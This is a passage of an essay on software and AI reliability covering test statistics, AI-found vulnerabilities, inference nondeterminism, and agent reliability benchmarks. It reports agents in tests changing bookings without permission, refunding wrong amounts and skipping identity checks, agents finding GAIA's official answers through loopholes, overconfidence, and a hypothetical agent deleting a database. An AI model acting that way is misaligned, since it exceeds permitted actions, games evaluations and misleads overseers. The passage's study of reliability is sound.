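A buyer who can't afford a proof might run the software many times and count the failures. Suppose it fails on a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing *n* runs without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound on *p* by looking for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

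(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Ten successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of about 26%.

| Success rate to support | Runs needed, with no failures | Time needed at one run an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | just over a day |
| 99% | 299 | 12 days |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4 months |
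| 99.99% | 29,956 | 3.4 years |

Showing 99% reliability takes about 300 runs if none fail, and about 470 if one does. The runs must also resemble real use. CrowdStrike could have tested its patterns a million times with a wildcard in the last field without learning what would happen if that field had no wildcard.

For the most critical systems, the required testing time becomes impractically long. Aviation regulators want failures that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by the same rule, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running day and night, the test would take 340 years.

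Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined two obvious ways to avoid the impractically long testing needed to demonstrate very low failure rates. Testers could fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate the improving trend, but at such low failure rates this also takes too long. Several teams could instead write separate versions of a program and combine the outputs by vote, but experiments had found that separate teams often make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Showing that the versions fail independently enough would again require an infeasible amount of testing.

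Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Under simple assumptions, a person with no earlier opinion who has watched a system run for *T* hours without failure should put the chance of another *t* hours without failure at *T*/(*T* + *t*). After a thousand failure-free hours, the chance of a further thousand is only 50%, and the chance of a further 9,000 is 10%. Evidence about how engineers built the system can justify better odds, but Littlewood and Strigini did not think it could justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

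Some software may well be that reliable. Airlines build up so many flying hours that a fleet's record can eventually support a much stronger claim than any test. But it is hard to show such reliability before the system enters service, which was also Parnas's complaint about the missile shield.

### AI systems that find old faults

Finding software faults has recently become easier. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that proved unusually good at computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a simple method. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model, in effect, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a fault might be, and ran the program to test the guess. Many copies worked in parallel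 on different files, and a final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

One of the faults was in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table showing which slice each block of the picture belongs to. It marks empty positions in the table with the number 65,535. Ordinary frames have only a handful of slices, but an attacker can construct one with so many that a real slice gets the same number. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of the picture and writes to memory it should leave alone. The underlying mistake dated from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010. Since then, repeated "fuzzing", in which testers feed a program millions of random files, had failed to find it. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the vulnerability very dangerous.

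The model also found a 27-year-old fault that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and yielded several dozen other findings. The run that found the fault cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Most of the faults the researchers looked for involved misuse of memory, which an existing tool can confirm automatically, so pass@k is the right measure here.

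Some software makers quickly fixed large numbers of faults. Partly thanks to AI, Mozilla repaired 423 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 258 in the whole of 2025, according to Security.NL's *Mozilla dichtte mede dankzij AI vorige maand ruim vierhonderd Firefox-lekken*. Two of the faults described in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) were 15 and 20 years old. According to the post, maintainers had regarded AI bug reports mostly as "unwanted slop" only months earlier, and the change came from both better models and better ways of filtering their output. The Firefox team was still using AI models to find and fix faults in November, when Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warned in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that counts of published vulnerabilities do not reliably measure security.

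Repairs have gone much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for all its models as of 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

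The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate is not a reliable estimate for all 37,966. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports a warning, made about earlier figures, that the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed total also includes duplicates and faults that maintainers will not fix. Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports without outside review.

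Even the number of patches is uncertain. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed public ledger. VulnCheck had counted 202 in September. By either count, maintainers have patched less than an eighth of what they received.

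Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received from Anthropic. Poireault writes that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. Etn.se's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos* reports that other AI tools had already helped to clear two or three hundred bugs from curl, so it may be an unusually hard target. When few real faults are left, false alarms make up a larger share of the reports. Stenberg dismissed the excitement about Mythos as mainly marketing, but he considers AI tools much better at finding security flaws than older code analysers.

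Checking and repair both take skilled people. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. AI can also write patches. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company's customers used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Those customers were mostly repairing their own code, so they did not have to wait for a volunteer. They would still have needed to check the patches, judging by the title of *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), an October interview with the co-author of a study on the subject.

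All this weakens the assumption that software must keep improving at its old pace, though users may not notice much difference at first. The OpenBSD fault went unfixed for 27 years because ordinary traffic rarely triggers it, so removing it protects against attackers but doesn't make everyday crashes rarer. The fault in Falcon was a memory error of the kind these models are good at finding. The Amazon fault arose from the timing of several programs in different places, so a model examining one program on an isolated system would probably have missed it.

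Premise 2 holds up only as a claim that very high reliability is expensive, easiest to achieve in narrow jobs, and sometimes impossible to demonstrate in advance. That is a good reason to doubt a promise that a new system will be safe to run unsupervised next year, but it does not limit what a system can do when it works. By Anthropic's account, much of its own infrastructure depends on the open-source projects that Mythos Preview searched, and the thousands of undiscovered faults in those projects did not prevent the company from building the model.

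## How the errors of learned systems differ from software bugs

After the CrowdStrike outage, engineers found that a program had tried to read the twenty-first item in a list of 20. They added the missing check, and that particular crash should not happen again. Nobody can find and fix a specific mistake in this way when a language model invents a court case. Many people who work on AI therefore reply that the argument from buggy software is about the wrong kind of system, as Kurzweil did in 2001, long before such models existed. If they are right, decades of crashing programs are poor evidence about AI, but it does not follow that AI systems fail less often.

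### Mistakes without a faulty line

Suppose a payroll program pays nothing to anyone who works exactly 40 hours in a week, because one rule covers fewer than 40 hours and another covers more than 40. A programmer who reads the code can find the gap, change "fewer than 40" to "40 or fewer", and add a test that runs before every future release. The company can also list everyone the bug affected and pay them.

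Now suppose the company has a language model read employees' emails about their hours and work out their pay, and the model gets one 40-hour week wrong. There is no rule about 40 hours to correct, and searching the training text for the cause is hopeless. FineWeb, a public collection of such text, contains about 11 trillion words, which would take a person about 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night.

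Developers usually respond with more training or new instructions, and then test the model again. If it passes, they know only that it handles the emails they tested. The old mistake may come back when an employee writes "a normal full week" instead of "40 hours". Further training also shifts parameters that other answers depend on, so it can cause new mistakes. And the company can't easily list the affected employees, because no simple condition separates the emails the model misread from the rest.

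Developers of learned systems also know less in advance about what they are building. A payroll program has a bug if it departs from its specification. Nobody writes a full specification for a general language model, and users have found abilities that developers had not planned, such as working out where a photograph was taken. Developers can therefore miss what a model is able to do for the same reason that they struggle to foresee its failures.

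A model is entirely software, as some programmers who think this contrast is overdrawn point out. A computer produces every token by executing code, and a programmer could even write the parameters into a program as constants. But the resulting file would contain billions of unexplained numbers, and the programmer would have no better idea of which ones to change.

A stronger objection is that ordinary software is less orderly than the payroll example suggests. Some bugs appear only with certain data or hardware, many never get fixed, and the tests can be wrong too. The Amazon outage, for example, depended on an unlucky series of delays in several programs, so an engineer who ran the same programs again would probably have seen them work. Software bugs and the errors of learned systems still differ, mostly in how they can be repaired. Amazon's engineers could eventually describe the fault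 step by step and remove it, which the developers of a language model can rarely do.

Other engineers say none of this matters much if they treat the model as an unreliable component. They measure how often it fails, then add checks and backups until the whole system is dependable enough. This is sensible, and companies do build AI products this way. But the measured failure rate holds only for inputs like those in the test, and a model that reads free text will keep receiving inputs unlike those.

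### Why the same question gets different answers

The faulty payroll program makes the same mistake every week, but a language model's mistakes can come and go, partly because the software chooses randomly among likely tokens. Engineers can control this randomness. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the random numbers come from a program that gives the same series whenever it starts from the same "seed". Users can often set the "temperature" too, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At zero, it always picks the most likely one.

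A model at temperature zero often gives different answers to the same prompt, although in principle it should always give the same one. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes this to rounding, and says that the output can depend on whether a server processes the prompt alone or together with others.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. In BF16, a compact format that is common in AI, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, use the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

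- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is nearer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the computer rounds it up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which the computer rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which it again rounds down to 1.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, and a large model performs billions of additions for each token. The order varies because servers process several users' requests in one batch, and the order used by the fastest routines depends on the batch's size. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which considers this the main reason answers vary at temperature zero. Batch size changes with the load on the server, so the answer to a question can depend on how many other people are using the service.

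The company tested this by running one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. According to a forum summary, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, it got 80 different answers. When it switched to routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Tiny rounding errors can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely. Yuan and colleagues show where two runs of the same question diverged. In one run, the model gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Each run then continued from a different word, and over thousands of tokens of reasoning, such a difference can lead to a different answer.

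To measure the effect, they ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two types of graphics chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes. Accuracy varied most for a reasoning model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the set-ups was about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32, a format with more digits. The BF16 figure is large partly because the AIME set has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was about 1 point.

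Companies therefore accept this kind of variation in exchange for speed, and they can choose to avoid it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that gives repeatable answers but runs about 34% slower on average. Thinking Machines Lab had reported a slowdown of 61.5% for its own version.

Repeatable answers would help researchers reproduce results and engineers study failures, but they would not make the model right more often. A model can give the same wrong answer every time it gets the same question, and rewording the question slightly may still change the answer.

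An agent's behavior also varies between runs for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Hydari and Iqbal imagine a customer who sends the same message to a support agent several times. In one run the agent asks a clarifying question, in another it checks the account first, and in a third it recommends passing the case to a human. The agent may have retrieved different documents, or a lookup may have timed out. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent web pages or databases from changing between runs.

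### Errors that another attempt can fix

Variation between runs is a nuisance, but it also means that a majority vote can remove many of a learned system's mistakes. Voting can't help a program that repeats the same error on every run. If a model answers a two-choice question correctly 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, the majority of five attempts will be right about 94% of the time.

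Although voting removes scattered errors, the same vote lowers accuracy when the model tends towards the wrong answer. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five answers will be right about 32% of the time.

Learned systems also handle untidy input better than conventional software. A payroll program may reject a form because someone typed "forty" in a box meant for digits, whereas a language model will usually interpret the entry correctly. But the rejection alerts somebody to the problem, and a model that misinterprets its input may give no warning.

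How much a second attempt is worth depends on whether a model's errors are mostly scattered or mostly consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this, in research that came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave models the same question many times and split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time, and close to 1 if nearly all the error comes from scatter.

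A question with two possible answers shows what the measure captures. If the model picks the right answer with probability *p*, then in the squared-error version of the formula

bias² = 2(1 − *p*)²

variance = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

error = 2(1 − *p*)

Dividing the variance by the error gives *p*, the probability of a correct answer. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would therefore have an error-incoherence of 0.8, while one that always solves the same 80% of the questions and never solves the rest would have an error-incoherence of 0.

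### Do errors become more random?

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the openly available Qwen3 models, all released in the first half of 2025. The tests included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, questions about AI safety and 500 programming tasks. They collected at least 30 answers per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples before the question, using ten sets and collecting three answers for each. For the programming tasks, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed.

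The paper's clearest finding is that errors became more scattered as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for every frontier model and type of task tested. On two-answer questions, the formula alone would not produce this result, because models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, and lower accuracy by itself would reduce the score.

However, harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so it is difficult to tell whether the difficulty or the length scatters the answers. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments do not settle the paper's conclusion. Hägele and colleagues partly address this problem by also comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more scattered, although their accuracy was about the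 same. Difficulty therefore cannot be the only explanation, but the comparison doesn't show that the extra length caused the scatter, because a model may take longer to finish when its reasoning has already gone off track.

The results on model size are much less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both the easy and the hardest general-knowledge questions. Their errors on the easy questions were also more consistent, but on the hardest questions the share of error due to scatter stayed level or rose, a trend the researchers call noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained very small networks, with at most 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks learned the right target faster than they learned to reach it consistently, but these networks are very different from a commercial language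 model.

The blogger RobertM criticized an earlier version of the paper in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He wrote that the results on model size were mixed at best. In Gemma 3, another family of models, larger models made more consistent errors on four of the five groups of questions. He also objected to the word "incoherence", which the paper later changed to "error-incoherence". A rock would count as perfectly coherent, and a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would count as extremely incoherent even though it almost never fails.

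A reply from the paper's side acknowledged that the word had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for future AI. The current version uses the narrower term. Another critic, in *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding about length but thinks the measure lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

With these corrections, the study is useful evidence that much of these models' error on long tasks was scatter, which repetition can reduce. In one test, the researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, so averaging ten answers cut it to a tenth, but bias did not change.

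Averaging several runs is hardest when an action cannot be undone, which is also when it is most needed. If an agent deletes a database in one run, averaging that run with nine others in which it did not will not restore the data. Hägele and colleagues make the same point. They also cite evidence that errors are more alike across larger models, so having models from several companies vote may help less than one would expect.

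Models can also catch some of their own mistakes. When the researchers let the models reason more, accuracy rose, and the errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. They think the models were correcting earlier steps. But they cite a study in which deleting the failed lines of reasoning improved accuracy, and conclude that models were still very poor at correcting themselves. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results are better evidence of the kinds of errors to expect than of how often current models make them.

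The counterargument to the argument from buggy software is therefore about half right. App crashes are little evidence of what a learned system will be able to do, but learned systems have their own reliability problem, which is harder to fix. Doubts about a deployment forecast are better based on the record of learned systems than on crashes in ordinary software.

### The ordinary software around the model

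Both kinds of failure occur in commercial products. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI combine a language model with a large amount of ordinary software, which gives the model the right files, runs its commands and keeps track of the conversation. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines bugs that users publicly reported in these three products.

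They started from reports that the companies had labelled as bugs and closed by 12 December 2025, then removed duplicates, reports about abandoned features and user errors. This left 3,864 bugs, of which 2,343 were in Claude Code, 1,192 in Codex and 329 in Gemini CLI. About 67% stopped some function from working properly. In one case, Codex displayed a change to a file instead of making it. Another 18% made the product awkward or confusing to use, and just under 2% were security problems.

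The researchers read each report and the discussion below it to find the cause:

| Cause | Share of bugs |
|---|---|
| Connections to other services and programs | 21.4% |
| Configuration and installation | 15.9% |
| Keyboard input and screen display | 11.1% |
| Differences between operating systems and other platforms | 10.5% |
| The AI model's behaviour | 10.0% |
| Limits on time, memory or context | 8.1% |
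| Running commands | 6.8% |
| Keeping track of the session | 6.5% |
| Handling files | 5.6% |
| Permissions and security | 4.1% |

A programmer in 1995 would have recognized most of the causes. For example, Claude Code failed to start on one user's computer because the computer had an unsupported version of another program.

The model could cause more than a tenth of the trouble, because Zhang and colleagues largely leave out one-off wrong answers. They regard these as a sign of the model's instability rather than as bugs, and they say that users rarely report them. A programmer who gets a bad answer is more likely to ask again than to file a report. The model's share of the bugs was 15% for Codex and 7% for Claude Code, but this doesn't show that Claude's model made fewer mistakes, because the percentages also depend on how many ordinary bugs each product had. The counts also don't measure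 how often the products fail, since nobody divided them by the number of times people used the products.

Some of the reports concern the connection to the companies' servers, where the models run. In 403 cases, about 10% of the total, users saw an error message from the server or another service. In another 124, the connection failed or timed out. Some of the error messages probably resulted from badly formed requests rather than servers that were down, but the effect on the user is much the same, because the model can't do any work if the server doesn't answer.

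Such a product works only when both the model and the software around it work. If the model handles 95% of tasks correctly, the software works 98% of the time, and their failures are independent, the product succeeds on about 93% of tasks. The real figure may be somewhat higher, because an agent can sometimes recover from a software failure, for instance by running a command again after a timeout. But if the software fails unrecoverably on 2% of tasks, the product would succeed on only 98% even with a perfect model, and any further improvement would have to come from ordinary debugging.

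## Whether AI reliability is rising as fast as capability

AI agents make elementary mistakes. A more serious objection to AI forecasts than crashing apps is that each new generation of agents solves harder problems without becoming much more dependable. If that continued, an agent could do original mathematics in 2028 and still be unfit to handle an airline refund unsupervised. Forecasters who use rising test scores to predict when office work will be automated would then be too early, even if they were right about the scores.

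The main evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Accuracy, meaning the success rate, rose steeply over that period, but reliability, which they divide into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, improved only a little.

### How the tests worked

The researchers used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that people find fairly easy but that take an agent several steps, such as searching the web, opening a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline and deals with a simulated customer. It succeeds only if the airline's database ends up exactly as it should, for example with the right flight changed. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

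Every agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature to zero, so that differences between runs came from sources such as rounding and server load. They then repeated the tasks with three kinds of disturbance:

- Faults: whenever the agent used a tool, there was a 20% chance that the test program would interfere, usually by simulating a timeout, a server error or a refused connection.
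- Changed formats: the same information arrived in a different form. A departure time of 14:00 became 2:00 PM, for example, and "flight_number" became "flightNumber".
- Rephrasing: the language model GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words.

The robustness score is the success rate with the disturbance divided by the success rate without it, capped at 1. An agent that normally solves 60% of tasks but solves 54% when they are rephrased scores 0.9.

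To test predictability, the researchers asked each agent after every task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident about its successes than about its failures. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

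GPT-4o assessed safety by checking the record of each run for rule violations. On τ-bench, these included changing a booking without permission, refunding the wrong amount, skipping an identity check and giving in to a customer who demanded an exception.

### What improved and what did not

Compliance with the rules improved greatly. In Princeton University's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, two agents that solved 45% and 50% of the tasks kept all the rules 78% of the time. Three agents that solved 79% to 83% kept them 97% to 99% of the time. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations.

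Calibration also improved, most clearly in Anthropic's Claude models, although every agent was still overconfident on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that companies have trained their models to be less overconfident, but they can't confirm this because the training is secret. Some of the improvement may come simply from agents succeeding more often. If an agent always claims 90% confidence, it goes from badly to perfectly calibrated when its success rate rises from 40% to 90%, even though it has learned nothing about its own limits.

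Discrimination, an agent's ability to tell which tasks it has failed, improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated and even got worse in some recent models. It is scored from 0 to 1, and guessing scores 0.5. In the main table of the Princeton researchers' *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the most accurate agent solves 80% of its tasks but scores 0.54 on discrimination, barely better than guessing.

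Most agents handled faults and changed formats almost perfectly, but the fault test was easier than it sounds. In the published procedure, the test program retried a failed call up to three times before the agent saw the failure, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries had about a 10% chance of failing (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent saw only about 2% of calls fail.

Rephrasing caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, where an agent that slightly misreads a question may search the web for the wrong thing. These scores are also approximate, because a rewritten question is not always equally hard. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewrite mentions both France and Paris, so the agent has less to work out.

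Consistency barely improved, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in every run but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used on GAIA varied a lot. According to the Princeton University tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable.

### A consistency score that failure can raise

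The consistency score is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time.

This can make progress look like decline. Suppose three generations of a model attempt the same ten tasks:

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
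| Tasks always solved | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Tasks solved half the time | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Tasks never solved | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Success rate | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| pass^5 | 20% | 41% | 81% |
| Consistency score | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The success rate and pass^5, the chance of succeeding five times out of five, rise with each generation. Any customer would prefer the third model, but the first has the best consistency score because it fails the same eight tasks every time. If a model improves gradually, it solves many tasks only sometimes before it solves them reliably, and its consistency score falls in the meantime.

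The real results show signs of this. In the Princeton University tracker's main table, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of its tasks and scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, the fifth-highest of the 15 agents. An agent that solves 50.3% has the lowest consistency score, 0.55. The four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that some models are more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they keep failing them. They also find that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The formula explains part of this result more simply, since a small model is likely to have more tasks that it always fails.

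The formula is still a reasonable measure of whether an agent does the same thing each time. Consistency matters because a company that knows which eight tasks the first model fails can give them to somebody else, which it can't do if the failed tasks change from one run to the next. The same research group advises in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that more accurate models may be less consistent. This is true, but it is less alarming than it sounds, because a lower score doesn't mean that the agent has become less dependable on any task.

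Because of a calculation error, an earlier preprint of the paper gave a consistency score of zero to every task on which the five runs did not all agree. A task solved four times out of five now scores 0.36. The researchers corrected the error after four readers pointed it out, so the consistency figures in articles about the preprint are out of date. They also closed several loopholes that let agents find GAIA's official answers, including copies of the test on the web.

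### What is left of the headline finding

The formula can't explain the whole gap between accuracy and reliability, because the consistency of outcomes counts for only one ninth of the overall reliability score. That score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and the consistency of outcomes is a third of the consistency part.

Other choices matter more. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score and was already close to its maximum for most agents, so it had little room to rise. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the score because they did not want an average to hide rare disasters. This is sensible, but it removes one of the areas where agents improved most. Including predictability has the opposite effect, since it tends to rise with accuracy. The researchers measure it by the squared gap between confidence and result, so an agent that is always 100%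 confident gets a score equal to its success rate.

The two scales are also hard to compare. Across the 15 agents in the tracker's main table, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Because the lowest reliability score is 0.69, reliability can rise from there by at most 31 points on a 100-point scale, while accuracy spans 63 points. Reliability still lags when both are measured by distance from a perfect score, but the gap is smaller. The most accurate agent's failure rate is about a quarter of the least accurate agent's, and the most reliable agent's shortfall is a little over 40% of the least reliable agent's.

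For a company that wants the right answer every time, pass^k is a more direct measure. The testing company Artificial Analysis made it the main score of a test in which agents attempt 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents five times each. Its *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) reported in August that the best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 54% of the questions on all five attempts. In a later edition of the company's leaderboard, *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, Gemini 3.7 Flash led with 60%. The best average success rate rose from 66% to 71% between the two editions, so both measures rose at about the same pace. However, a rise of 6 points on an 80-question test is only about five questions.

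Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 20% of the questions on all five attempts, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did so for 57.5%. That difference is too large to be chance. It shows that repeatable success can improve quickly, though a single test of analysts' work can't show that reliability is rising everywhere.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

In an appendix to their paper, Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability would follow automatically if a model became perfectly accurate, since it would be consistent and could safely give every answer with full confidence. They consider this irrelevant in practice because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect that to remain true because people keep designing harder tests as models improve.

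They also argue that two models with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter. Failures on a fixed set of tasks are easier to investigate and avoid than failures that occur on different tasks each time. A model may also do well on a test's standard wording but much worse when somebody rephrases it.

The argument that equally accurate models can differ in reliability is convincing, and the spreadsheet test provides an example. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 5 both averaged a 64% success rate, but Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini solved only 41% of the questions on all five attempts, compared with 54% for Opus 5.

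The argument about harder tests is much weaker for forecasts about jobs. Test makers replace a test once models can pass it, but processing airline refunds does not get harder because agents have improved. If a job stays the same, growing capability could eventually make the remaining failures too rare to matter.

How rare failures would have to be depends on the job. In a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues wrote that unsupervised, high-stakes work would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubted that agents based on language models were on track to reach it. They also listed reasons they could be wrong. One was that reliability might still be improving quickly, even if more slowly than capability. If the trend they had measured continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years.

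They did not believe in the straight line, because they expected the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. This is plausible, but they offered it as an expectation, not a finding. Even if the steps are equally hard, that would not determine how long each one takes. If each took a year, an agent at 90% would reach 99.9% in two years.

### From unreliable agents to slow automation

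*AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay published in June 2026, applies the argument to jobs. Its author accepts that AI can do astounding things at its best but thinks forecasters pay too much attention to those moments. The author argues that agents are too unreliable now for most white-collar work and will probably remain so, and concludes that AI is unlikely to automate or displace most of that work in the foreseeable future.

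For the first claim, the author adds ten recent benchmarks to the findings of Rabanser and colleagues. The best results at the time were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best result cited |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Banking | Customer support using 698 bank documents | 37% on average, 21% on all four attempts |
| CAR-bench | A voice assistant in a car, including whether it recognises its limits | 58% on all three attempts |
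| HiL-Bench | Noticing missing information and asking for it | 29% at least once in three attempts |
| SWE Atlas | Explaining, testing and reorganising code | 44–49% |
| FACTS | Factual accuracy | 71% |
| TaxBench | Tax questions from real clients | 78% on average, 29% on all five attempts |
| SusVibes | Writing code that works and is secure | 73% worked, 29% was secure |
| SciConBench | Drawing conclusions from medical research | Quality score of 33% |
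| LOCA-Bench | Working with growing amounts of text | 96% at 8,000 tokens, 15% at 256,000 |
| AA-Briefcase | Projects that take an office several weeks | 3% |

The author also cites a finding by Pan and colleagues from early 2026 that 68% of agents in real use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Even recent models broke rules in tests by Rabanser and colleagues. By the essay's count, GPT-5.5 committed medium- or high-severity violations on 6% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%.

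These ten results are good evidence that agents in mid-2026 could not take over most office jobs unsupervised. They are weaker evidence about reliability as distinct from capability, because only three of them measure repeated success. Most of the others are average success rates, which the author criticises other people for relying on. An agent that fails 63% of banking tasks may be unable to do most of them.

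Comparing average and repeated success gives a rough idea of whether an agent's failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in some. If an agent had the same 37% chance on every banking task, it would succeed four times in a row on only about 2% of them. It actually did so on 21%, so it must have been fairly dependable on some tasks and very unlikely to succeed on others. On TaxBench, a uniform 78% chance would give five successes in a row 29% of the time, which matches the cited result. Either the failures were spread almost evenly over the tasks, or someone calculated the 29% from the 78% instead of counting repeated successes. If the failures were spread evenly, a majority vote over several attempts would remove many of them.

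### The same benchmarks later in 2026

The banking figure was soon out of date. Sierra, whose researchers developed the test, had also put the best score at about 37%. By December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranked Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3% and showed two other models above 50%. Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, so differences in set-up may account for part of the rise. The best agent still failed almost half of the tasks.

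The 3% figure for AA-Briefcase is harder to update. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on 3% of the tasks, or about three of 91. This is a demanding standard. If a task had 20 independent criteria and an agent met each of them 90% of the time, the agent would meet all 20 on about 12% of attempts. A human analyst might also miss one. But on 31 tasks no model met even half of the criteria, so small slips don't fully explain the low score.

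By November, Claude Fable 5 had dropped out of the top 15 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, and all 15 models on that list had come out since July. The ranking uses Elo scores, which compare models with one another, so it shows rapid improvement but not how many tasks the best model now completes without a mistake.

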